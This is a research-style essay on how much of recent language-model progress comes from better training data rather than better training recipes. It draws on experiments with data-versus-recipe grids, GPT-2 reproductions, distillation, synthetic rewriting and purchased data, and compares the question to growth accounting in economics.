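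Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with larger gains. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimated a 7× gain at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski and colleagues, 2024) estimated 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates differ widely, since the larger one is for the smaller budget. Gundlach and colleagues now acknowledge that the gains from newer ways of scaling the number of experts may depend on scale, but they exclude these methods because they came after the period studied.

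### Recipes from one year on data from another

Beren Millidge called for a different kind of experiment in 2025. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge argued that few recent changes to architectures or optimizers had made a large difference, while datasets had improved enormously. The main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributed most of the difference to training text that matched the skills people test, such as mathematics and coding.

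The Qwen3 example does not settle the question, because Qwen3 also trained on much more text and so used more compute per parameter. Millidge said the argument was based on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training both an old and a new recipe on both an old and a new dataset, with the same compute.

Patel and Han ran a small public version of this test. They chose one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained models with five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokenizer and context length throughout. For each combination of recipe and dataset, they tried several model sizes and picked the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from that dataset,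 so the comparison excludes gains from better splits of compute between model size and training data.

They then scored the models on the ten OLMES benchmarks. To calculate a multiplier, they found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or dataset reached the older one's score at a given budget. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset had a gain of 12.0× and the newest recipe 3.7×. The natural logarithms of these gains are 2.48 and 1.31, so data accounts for 66% of the combined log gain and the recipe for 34%.

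The gains are 1.51× per year for data (1.45× to 1.57×) and 1.24× per year for recipes (1.19× to 1.29×). The ranges are one standard deviation either way. Patel and Han expect the real uncertainty for recipes to be larger because they could tune only the learning rate, and only to a limited extent.

The choice of test also affects individual results. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, a later model, scored better than GPT-2's recipe at the smaller budgets but worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP. But on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, it had a lower loss than GPT-2's recipe.

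### The combined gain is much smaller than the product

If the two gains multiplied, the newest recipe and dataset together would cut the compute needed by a factor of 44. But Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. The uncertainty range of 1.49× to 1.65× a year corresponds to about 11× to 20× over that period, so this uncertainty does not explain the difference.

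Yet they describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. They base this on a grid of 49 models, one for each combination of recipe and dataset, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in the scores.

Both findings can hold because the 88% is an average over the whole grid, while the combined gain compares only the oldest pair with the newest. A large overlap between the newest recipe and the newest dataset would change the average only slightly.

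Score gains can also add up even when the compute savings don't multiply. Suppose a model scores 6 points above the baseline. If it loses 2 points each time its compute is halved, it matches the baseline after three halvings, an 8× saving. If it loses 3 points per halving, it matches the baseline after two, a 4× saving. The combined saving will therefore be smaller than the product of the separate savings if the newest pair loses points faster as its compute falls.

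The combined gain also means that the value of each improvement depends on which comes first. If 12.0× and 3.7× are both gains over the 2019 starting point, these are the possible splits:

| Method | Gain from data | Gain from recipe | Data's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the separate gains | 12.0× | 3.7× | 66% |
| Improve the data first | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Improve the recipe first | 4× | 3.7× | 52% |

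Averaging the two orders gives data a log share of 72%. Data has the larger share in every row, but barely more than half when the recipe is improved first. The gains overlap about as much as in the other experiment. The logarithm of the combined gain is 71% of the sum of the logarithms of the separate gains here, and 67% for Gundlach and colleagues' change from LSTM to modern transformer.

### What a small run leaves out

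Patel and Han argue that research on recipes has still mattered, mainly by making very large runs possible. As models grow, parameter updates can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can make training too slow. Changes to normalization and initialization help keep updates stable, and more efficient ways of computing attention help with memory and communication.

A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP barely reflects improvements in training stability at larger scales. If an old recipe trains stably at 10¹⁹ FLOP but fails at 10²⁵, the newer recipe may look only slightly better in the smaller experiment, even though no amount of extra compute would let the old one match it. Patel and Han had a mild version of this problem when their GPT-3 recipe became unstable on one dataset. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and newer learning-rate schedules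 save little compute but make training more reliable.

This is a good reason not to extend the 3.7× to frontier models, but it does not show that recipes saved more compute than data at the scale of the experiment. Nobody has published a similar grid at frontier scale. The data gain might also shrink, since strict filtering helps less when models are large and text is scarce.

Patel and Han's 2025 recipe also leaves out an important change, mixture-of-experts, because OLMo-2 doesn't use it. If including it multiplied the recipe gain by 2, data's log share would fall from 66% to 55%. If it multiplied the gain by 7, the share would fall to 43%. These figures are only illustrations, since the 7× estimate is for loss at a thousand times the compute.

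### Reproducing GPT-2

Public attempts to reproduce GPT-2 provide a further check because contributors record each change. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Andrej Karpathy reported that nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models, could beat GPT-2's CORE score for about $73. Training the original model cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Karpathy credited better chips, software, algorithms and data, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

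Byrnes suggested a possible division: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from running the same operations more efficiently, and 8× from better data. Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed, and data accounts for 56% of that reduction on a log scale, a lower share than Patel and Han's. Except for the hardware figure, these are untested guesses that multiply to the known total.

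The project's own records are better evidence. nanochat's *Leaderboard* (2026) lists the time needed to beat GPT-2's score on eight H100 chips:

| Main change | Training time | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Less precise, faster arithmetic | 3.04 to 2.91 hours | 1.04× |
| Larger batches | 2.91 to 2.76 hours | 1.05× |
| FineWeb-Edu replaced by ClimbMix | 2.76 to 2.02 hours | 1.37× |
| Recipe changes found by an AI agent | 2.02 to 1.80 hours | 1.12× |

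The switch to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset accounts for about 60% of the total gain on a log scale. Karpathy also reduced the model from 26 to 24 layers and trained it on more tokens per parameter, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the data. The benchmark is also noisy. Seven runs with ClimbMix scored between 25.1 and 26.8, and the score to beat was 25.7.

Karpathy had earlier tried FineWeb, DCLM's text and the dataset used for OLMo, but each gave worse results than FineWeb-Edu. A log of successful steps leaves out such failures, so it will make changing the data look more reliable than it is. The DCLM result is surprising, because Li and colleagues, who also used CORE, found that DCLM's text beat FineWeb-Edu with half as many tokens. Their model was much larger and trained on far more text, though, and a dataset's advantage can depend on both.

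The last step changed only the recipe, and how much it helped depends on the measure. The new recipe raised the average CORE score to 26.9, well above the target, but the loss was only slightly lower than in the previous record. Karpathy did not want the loss to get worse, which limited how much he could shorten the run. The change would probably have saved more time if CORE had been the only requirement.

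### A competition with fixed data

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small model to a fixed loss on FineWeb in the least time. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) forbid any change to the training text. The first entry took 45 minutes on eight H100s and used 10 billion tokens. By October 2025 the record was 2.3 minutes with 0.73 billion tokens. Training was 19 times as fast and used a fourteenth of the tokens, so most of the improvement came from learning more from each token. The rest came largely from running the operations faster.

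METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement in under two years. The improvement was this large partly because the starting point was poorly tuned. The second entry was 1.4 times as fast after one contributor adjusted the learning rate and added rotary position encoding.

Progress was slower when measured from the original GPT-2. METR cites two analyses that put the gain in FLOP efficiency at about 1.6× to 1.7× a year. In one of them, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach estimated about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed. That rate compounds to about 17× over six years, which is more than either the 3.7× that Patel and Han found for recipes or the 12.0× they found for data.

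This higher figure shows how much the result depends on which recipe represents each year. OLMo-2's developers wanted a recipe that would work for large models, whereas the speedrun's contributors tuned theirs for one small model, one dataset and one target loss. A dataset tuned as intensively for OLMES might also have gained more than 12×.

Some, but not all, of the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models. In January 2025, when the record for the 124-million-parameter model was 15 times as fast as the baseline, the same methods made training a 350-million-parameter model about 12 times as fast. An October 2024 version, which was at least 3.4 times as fast on the small model, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to GPT-2's benchmark performance for 40% of the cost of Karpathy's earlier reproduction. Karpathy found that some of the speedrun's methods did not help nanochat.

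### Why the two experiments do not contradict each other

Gundlach and colleagues and Patel and Han were measuring largely different things:

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of performance | Loss on C4 | Average score on ten benchmarks |
| Period | 2012 to 2023 | 2019 to 2025 |
| Starting point | LSTM | GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText |
| Training text | C4 for every model | One dataset for each year |
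| Better allocation | Included in the total | Excluded |
| Largest training run | About 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Scale of the main result | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, by extrapolation | 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The choice of starting model affects the result most. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the fitted curves give the transformer a compute advantage of about 130× over the LSTM. If Patel and Han had started with an LSTM and found the same advantage, their total gain from model changes would have been about 480× instead of 3.7×, and data's share of the total gain, measured in logs, would have been 29% instead of 66%. This calculation is rough because it mixes loss with benchmark scores, but it shows that including one earlier invention is enough to make model changes save more compute than data changes.

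The result also depends on the measure, because benchmark scores reflect more of the gain from better data than loss on ordinary web text does. Ultra-FineWeb, the newest dataset Patel and Han tested, had a particular advantage on the OLMES benchmarks because its developers used benchmark scores to decide which text to keep.

The gain from better data also depends on scale and on the baseline dataset. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so it does not have to repeat any text. A run of 10²¹ FLOP would use about 58 billion tokens, which is more than six passes over the dataset. The advantage of a larger modern dataset over OpenWebText should therefore grow with compute, even if its advantage over an equally large but less filtered dataset shrinks.

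The two experiments overlap only in testing later improvements to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that four of these changes together cut compute by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Patel and Han found a larger gain from recipes, a factor of 3.7 for a longer list of changes, even though their results favor data overall.

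## What do synthetic, distilled and purchased data add, and what do the figures leave out?

Filtering web text takes so little compute that leaving it out of C barely changes the measured gains. Other sources of better data take much more compute or money: the outputs of a larger model, text that a model rewrites or generates, and examples or practice tasks that people are paid to make. These can make a training run look far more efficient than it is, because much of that compute and money is spent outside the run.

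### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

In one form of distillation, the larger model (the teacher) assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and the student learns to match those probabilities instead of learning only which token came next. If the text reads "she poured a cup of tea", the teacher's probabilities also show that "coffee" was a likely alternative to "tea" and "gravel" was not. The student therefore gets more information from each token. Developers can also train a student on text that the teacher generates, which does not require access to the teacher's probabilities.

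An early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, it took only about 3% of BERT's training compute, which looks like a gain of about 33×. To see what this leaves out, let C₀ be the compute that ordinary training would need for the same performance, S the cost of training the student, G the cost of running the teacher to produce its outputs, and T the cost of training the teacher. If k students share the teacher, then:

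Reported gain = C₀/S

Full gain = C₀/(S + G + T/k)

Suppose training BERT took 100 units of compute, so T is 100 and S is 3. Also setting C₀ to 100 is slightly generous, since reaching 97% of BERT's performance should take a little less. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training it. If the 3% covers only the student's own training, then with these model sizes G is about 0.56 × S, or 1.7 units.

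| Students sharing the teacher | Teacher's training cost per student | Total cost per student | Full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104.7 | 0.96× |
| 10 | 10 | 14.7 | 6.8× |
| 100 | 1 | 5.7 | 18× |
| Teacher's training not counted | 0 | 4.7 | 21× |

Distillation saves no compute if the teacher is used for only one student. Even if the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted, running it lowers the gain from 33× to 21×. Larger teachers take more compute to run. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, running it takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training the student.

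Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied the same trade-off with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They fitted a scaling law to the results and used it to find the best way to train a student of a given size. Ordinary training always gave a lower loss than distillation if the compute budget had to cover training a teacher for just one student. If a teacher already existed, distillation gave a lower loss up to a certain compute budget, which was higher for larger students. They also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because beyond some point the student can't imitate it well.

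Distillation helps companies that are behind more than it helps the leader, which has no better teacher to learn from. A follower can learn from a model that another company trained, so the teacher's training compute does not count toward the follower's own. In Epoch AI's example, the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation could let developers reproduce that model's capabilities with less compute, but would not let them reach higher capabilities with another 10²⁵ FLOP. This limit is not strict, since Busbridge and colleagues found that some students had a lower loss than their teachers.

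Leading developers still benefit when they distill their largest models into cheaper products. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposed this as the main reason the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality has fallen by about 3× a year. That decline doesn't show that the strongest models now take less compute to train.

Distillation can also make growth in compute look like software progress. Suppose a trailing lab trains a new student model every year with the same method and 10²³ FLOP, while the compute used to train the leading teacher models quadruples each year. The students improve because their teachers do. An estimate based on the students' training compute would attribute the whole improvement to better software, although much of it came from the extra compute used to train the teachers.

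### Rewriting text instead of repeating it

A model can also turn existing pages into new training text, for example by rewriting an article as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. When text is scarce, the simplest alternative is to repeat the original. The DatologyAI team (2025), in *BeyondWeb*, compared these options by training 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each and averaging their scores on 14 benchmarks:

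| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion different tokens of web text | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion of a model's continuations | 46.2% |
| BeyondWeb, the company's mixture with rewritten text | 50.4% |

Continuations worked as well as fresh text, but the model that wrote them, Llama 3.1 8B, had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens. Llama could have added facts not in the original pages, so part of the gain may be a form of distillation.

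DatologyAI, which sells data curation, also reported a much larger saving. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the company's BeyondWeb dataset needed 23 billion tokens to match the same model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a 7.7× gain. But RedPajama is lightly filtered, while DatologyAI started from a high-quality part of DCLM, so the 7.7× includes the effect of ordinary curation. The gain over Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset, was 2.7×.

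Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on generated textbooks alone was clearly worse. The web text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering, so the speedup over a well-filtered dataset could be smaller.

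These figures leave out the compute that generated the text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included it with this formula:

C_total = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriting model, and R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. The 4 consists of 2 operations per parameter to read each original token and 2 to write each new one. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to rephrase their text. If their 5–10× saving held at every model size, the formula would reduce it as follows:

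| Parameters in the trained model | Generation cost relative to training | Saving after generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.56× | 2.0× to 3.9× |
| 3 billion | 0.52× | 3.3× to 6.6× |
| 30 billion | 0.05× | 4.8× to 9.5× |

This assumes that each model needs its own rewrites. A developer who reuses them spreads the compute over several models. Rewriting also adds proportionally less compute as models grow, because the rewriting model does not have to grow with them. Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than one with 8 billion, and the DatologyAI team found little benefit beyond 3 billion. A more elaborate method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) used 5.0 times as much total compute as simple repetition for a 400-million-parameter model, but 2.6 times as much for a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

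Roberts and colleagues estimated that, counting the compute used to generate rewrites, the best share of rewrites in the training data rises from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. They tested this by training 22-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu and rewrites of it. The mixture with 32% rewrites had an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the original text alone.

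Most of that improvement came from a few kinds of text. Code, one of the 16 test sources, accounts for a third of it. The loss fell by 37% on code but by only about 1% on WikiText-103, one of the tests that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress. An estimate based on Wikipedia text would therefore miss almost all of the gain.

The rewriting model, SmolLM2, had trained on better code and mathematics than FineWeb-Edu contains, so the rewrites probably passed on some of what it had learned. Its training took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times the new model's compute budget, and Roberts and colleagues did not include this compute. If 100 models shared the rewriter, its training would add 11% to the compute used for each.

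A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. Roberts and colleagues trained models to rewrite text, using only 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and a stronger model's rewrites of 1,000 documents, which taught them the task. They then trained new models of the same size as these rewriters, up to 3 billion parameters, on mixtures of the original text and the rewriters' versions of it. At every size, the best mixture gave a lower loss than repeating the original text any number of times. For the 3-billion-parameter model, repetition alone made the loss worse after three passes. Training the rewriter took as much compute as one pass over the text. Counting it would add only 4% to the largest budget, which was equal to 24 passes.

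This is good evidence that rewriting can get more out of scarce text, not only pass on a stronger model's knowledge. But the rewrites helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM's text instead of FineWeb-Edu. The gains from filtering and rewriting therefore overlap, and multiplying them would overstate the total.

The effect of model size on this benefit is less clear. Kang and colleagues' fits suggested that larger models tolerate a smaller share of synthetic text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), however, synthetic text reduced the loss more for a 1.5-billion-parameter model than for a 300-million-parameter one. The second study had only 200 million tokens of real text, so training a large model would soon require repeating it many times. That scarcity may explain the difference.

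### Data that resembles the test

Developers can also choose or create data that resembles the tasks on which they will test a model. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and kept the top 10% of the text. On those benchmarks, the selected text had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8× over DCLM-Baseline when both came from the same pool of web pages, and 2.5× with another pool.

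The result reversed on 39 other benchmarks, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.2 when trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of the targeted text and 46.3 when trained on DCLM-Baseline. Whether the change in data saved compute therefore depended on which benchmarks were used. Even among the ten targeted benchmarks, the gain over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8× to 10.4×. The selection did not depend on leaked answers, since choosing pages with the benchmarks' training questions worked as well as choosing them with the test questions.

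Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, looked for this effect in 56 published models that had not yet been turned into assistants. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions. The remaining gap was half a point on both tests and was not statistically significant.

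The extra training for MMLU consisted of three passes over about 30 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the text that Meta used to train Llama 2 7B. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave similar training only to older models, those models gained a lead much like the one that newer models had held. A small amount of practice material can therefore produce what looks like a large saving in pretraining compute.

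Newer models may have learned other things of value. Developers increasingly overtrain small models, which could have hidden a real gain from better text. Practice at answering questions is also useful, because people want models that answer them well. But a gain on MMLU does not imply an equal gain in all of a model's abilities, and some of the 12.0× gain from data that Patel and Han measured on multiple-choice tests may be limited to answering such questions.

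### Paying people for data

Companies also pay people to make data they cannot find on the web. A doctor or programmer might write a difficult problem with a worked solution for a model to imitate. Contractors build reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice settings such as a copy of a shopping website or a piece of software with a bug. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model checks the results, and training makes successful behavior more likely.

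Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in August 2025, and suggests that its competitor Scale AI probably had similar revenue. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. These rough totals do not separate spending on experts from spending on environments.

Compute costs far more than data. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's filing for its stock market listing. Ten years of data spending at $5 billion a year would come to less than a tenth of that. Staff costs are harder to compare because employees do much of the work on data. They commission the examples, test the environments and discard those that do not help, and the totals for outside suppliers leave out this work.

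Data could account for a large share of progress even if companies spend relatively little on it. At most, a company's budget suggests that it expects the last dollar spent on data to be about as useful as the last dollar spent on compute. It does not show how much the data contributed in total.

The accounting used for distillation can also be applied to purchased data, in dollars. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training compute and $50 million on expert examples, and would have needed $300 million of compute without the examples. The compute-equivalent gain is 3×, but the saving in money is only 2×. If the cost of the examples is spread over five such models, the saving rises to 2.7×. Published estimates of algorithmic progress count only compute, so they would give 3× in both cases.

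### How little is known about gains after pretraining

Developers add most expert examples and environments after pretraining, where public evidence is weakest. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes reasoned that expert data almost certainly improves the best models, because companies would not otherwise spend billions on it. It should therefore reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, but Byrnes did not know by how much.

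Epoch AI lists only three estimates of post-training gains:

| Estimate | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, 2023 | Usually 5× to 30× for a single technique | Rough calculations |
| Ho and Berg, 2025 | About 10× from early reasoning models | Scores on science and mathematics tests |
| Anthropic's safety policy | 3× a year | Informal estimate without published reasoning |

None of these figures separates the effect of data from that of methods. Davidson and colleagues' range includes techniques that add no training data, such as giving a model access to tools. Reasoning models depend on a reinforcement-learning method and a supply of problems with checkable answers. If neither helps without the other, all of the gain appears when the second is added, whichever that is.

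A better estimate would need to count the compute developers spend on post-training, including the model's many attempts at each task. Epoch AI found too little public data on this compute to establish even a reliable trend.

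## Which of these gains come from research ideas?

A developer could halve the training compute it needs by inventing a better filter for web text, or by paying doctors and programmers to write examples. Halving it again would take new ideas if the developer relied on filtering, and more money if it relied on paid experts. Estimates of software progress count both gains in the same way, so they can't show how much of that progress came from research. Four tests help separate research from other sources of progress, but they often give conflicting results.

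### Four tests

One test is whether the gain consists of reusable knowledge or a stock of material. A developer that lost all its training text but kept its code and notes could use the same deduplication method on new web pages, but it would have to pay again for any examples that specialists had written.

Another test is whether the gain came from researchers or from other workers and spending. A company pays for both, but only the researchers' work is research effort. Gains also differ in whether developers can repeat them. Developers can commission new examples every year, but removing duplicate pages from a dataset helps only once.

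Finally, would more researchers produce more of the gain with the same data and compute? This question best fits a future in which AI systems take over AI research, because they would add research effort before anyone had built more chips or written more text.

The answers in this table are judgments, and some would change with the details of the case:

| Gain | Knowledge or material? | Who or what produced it? | Can developers repeat it? | Would more researchers alone produce more? |
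|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier | Knowledge: the method works on new pages | Researchers, by testing many candidates | Partly: better classifiers help, but less bad text remains each time | Yes, as far as the compute for tests allows |
| Deduplication method | Knowledge: the method works on any collection | Researchers | Mostly no: the copies are gone after the first pass | A little: they could choose better which copies to keep |
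| Larger crawl | Material | Engineers, servers and the people who write web pages | Yes, until new pages run short | No: a larger crawl is more data |
| Expert-written examples | Material | Paid specialists | Yes, while specialists outperform the model | Hardly: they could only choose better what to commission |
| Distilled dataset | Both: a method and the teacher's outputs | Researchers devised the method; compute and the teacher supplied the text | Yes, with each better teacher | A little: better selection helps, but more text takes more compute |
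| Chinchilla correction | Knowledge: a rule for any budget | Researchers, with more than 400 training runs | No: an optimal split leaves nothing to correct | Not now, though they might have found it sooner |
| Transformer's growing advantage | Knowledge, but the growth comes from scale | Researchers invented the architecture; larger budgets produced the growth | Yes, with each larger budget | No: at fixed compute the advantage stays the same |

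Researchers produced the Chinchilla rule and any developer can reuse it, but the field can make that correction only once. Expert-written examples come from people other than the researchers, but a company can keep buying more of them. An estimate of what researchers have achieved should therefore count the Chinchilla rule and leave out most of the value of the examples, while a forecast of which gains will continue over the next few years should count the examples and leave out the Chinchilla correction.

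The share of the transformer's advantage that should be credited to research also depends on the test. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the compute levels of 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute to match it. Their fitted curves give about 1,300 times at the scale of a notable model in 2023. On a log scale, about 60% of that larger advantage already existed at 2017 compute levels, and the other 40% appeared as developers trained larger models. Researchers still deserve some credit for the later part because they had to find ways to keep larger runs stable.

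### Is data a third category?

Millidge proposed dividing AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, because data improves for its own reasons. One is spending on specialists who supply worked examples. Millidge compared this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers turned specialists' knowledge into explicit rules. A forecaster who counts better data as algorithmic progress may expect it to grow with the number of researchers, when it may depend more on budgets and the supply of specialists.

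Gains from better data are also easy to mistake for gains from larger scale. Millidge expected that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's dataset would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. But probably nobody has trained such a model, so the public sees only the combined effect of more compute and better data.

A separate category makes the accounting clearer, but it does not show how much of the progress came from research. It includes both a new filter and a doctor's worked solution, although the two differ on all four tests.

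A reader of Byrnes's essay on algorithmic progress argued that synthetic data belongs with algorithms, because better synthetic data comes from better ways of making it. The reader's example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go. Its algorithm generated all of its training games by playing against itself, so it would be odd to credit its success to data. The reader added that human-written practice tasks would have been useless without the reinforcement-learning method that trains models on them, so it is hard to say which contributed more to the gain.

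This argument is convincing when the method itself produces new information. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a program can learn from its own games without being given the good moves in advance. Ordinary text has no rules that determine whether it is good, and a distilled dataset mostly passes on what the teacher learned from human writing. Making twice as much of it takes about twice the compute but no new idea. Roberts and colleagues' second experiment was closer to the Go case, because the rewriting models had little outside knowledge to pass on. So the method for making synthetic data comes from research, but the amount a developer makes depends mainly on compute.

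### Could automated researchers improve data?

Patel and Han report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that many past improvements in pretraining text look like the kind automated researchers could make by training models on different versions of the text and keeping whichever worked best. If so, automating AI research could considerably speed up improvements in data, even though people wrote the underlying text.

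The development of DCLM supports this view. Its simple word-based classifier beat more elaborate filters, a result that would have been hard to predict without trying them all. An AI system could plausibly run the same kind of search.

The main limit is the compute for the tests. With 12,000 hours on H100 chips, a lab could run ten of the standard tests or 109 of the shorter ones that Wang and colleagues devised. Researchers thus made roughly eleven times as many experiments possible with the same compute. But if the lab hired a hundred more researchers, they would have to share the same 109 tests, and many of their ideas would go untried. More researchers would probably produce more gains from filtering, but the gains would grow more slowly than the number of researchers.

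Curation also depends on a supply of good text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "human-quality ceiling", the highest quality of data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Filtering removes text far below this ceiling, and expert-written examples add material close to it. To exceed it, developers would have to create data better than any people have made, for example by letting a model think about a problem for a long time and training on the result.

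Forethought expects this to slow progress once, when data passes the ceiling, but not to stop it. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so people already build practice environments in which models learn to do better than human examples. Data in many areas has also been approaching the ceiling for some time, and if software progress has not slowed in those areas, the effect is probably small. By this reasoning, a developer could still repeat gains from better data after specialists had nothing left to teach the model, but would need a different and more expensive method.

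### Was the Chinchilla correction research?

Hoffmann and colleagues needed so many training runs to find the Chinchilla rule that one could credit much of the discovery to compute. A University of Chicago team that reviewed past advances for Epoch AI found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If this was true of the Chinchilla rule, more researchers with the same compute budget might not have found it any sooner.

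But an experiment that uses a lot of compute is still research. It produced evidence for the rule, which other developers can now apply without repeating the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues likewise include the split between parameters and tokens in their definition of an algorithm. They leave better data selection out of their total only because they consider the published estimates of its effect too uncertain.

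Later work also suggests that researchers could have found the rule with less compute. Porian and colleagues recovered it with models smaller than the largest one Kaplan and colleagues trained in 2020. More careful experiments at that scale could probably have revealed the mistake two years earlier, although Porian and colleagues already knew the mistake existed, which made it easier to trace.

### The same dispute in economics

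Economists had a similar dispute in the 1960s. In growth accounting, a method associated with Robert Solow, productivity growth is what remains after subtracting the contributions of labor and capital. Economists also call it the Solow residual:

productivity growth = output growth − (labor's share of income × labor growth + capital's share × capital growth)

The residual includes the effect of education, although many economists interpreted it as technical progress. If employers replace their workers with the same number of better-educated ones, output rises and the increase becomes part of the residual.

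Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, tested whether accurate measurement would make the residual negligible. They started with conventional figures for the US private economy from 1945 to 1965 and corrected one kind of error at a time:

| Correction, added to the ones above | Productivity growth per year | Share of output growth explained by inputs |
|---|---|---|
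| None (conventional figures) | 1.60% | 52% |
| Combine different goods and inputs consistently | 1.49% | 54% |
| Use better prices for buildings, equipment and inventories | 1.41% | 61% |
| Adjust for how intensively firms used labor and capital | 0.96% | 72% |
| Weight each type of capital by the cost of using it | 0.58% | 83% |
| Weight workers by education | 0.10% | 97% |

The education correction resembles counting a good token as more than one ordinary token. Jorgenson and Griliches grouped male workers by years of schooling and calculated

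growth in labor quality = Σ vₗ × (growth rate of eₗ)

where eₗ is the share of workers in group l and vₗ is that group's share of all wages. With their relative wages for 1959, an hour's work by a man with at least five years of college counted about 3.8 times as much as an hour's work by a man with at most four years of elementary school. As more workers moved into the better-paid groups, measured labor input grew faster than total hours.

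In *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), Denison rejected Jorgenson and Griliches's conclusion but not their education correction. His own index of workers' education grew by 0.75% a year from 1950 to 1962, as fast as the one they had used. But he put productivity growth over those years at 1.37 percentage points, while their method gave 0.30.

After adjusting for differences in definitions and data, Denison traced more than half of the remaining gap to the correction for how intensively firms used capital. Jorgenson and Griliches had based that correction on electric motors in factories and applied the same trend to all other capital. This implied that people were using their houses for more hours each year, although the output figures included no matching increase in housing services.

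Jorgenson and Griliches later revised their study and attributed much more growth to productivity, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *100 Years, the Centennial of the Survey of Current Business* (2021). The two sides still disagreed about how to measure capital. In *A Perspective on What We Know About the Sources of Productivity Growth* (2001), Griliches acknowledged that Denison had corrected "some of our overreaching" and that much of the residual remained unexplained.

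They also disagreed about what counts as an input. Jorgenson and Griliches adopted an earlier economist's view that cost is the "touchstone" of an input, and argued that knowledge accumulates like any other capital because people have to pay for it. Denison objected that they had not measured what research cost. He preferred to credit investment with the growth that would change if investment changed, and to treat knowledge the same way. By this rule, a better machine design counts as an advance in knowledge, even if a firm gets it by buying the machine.

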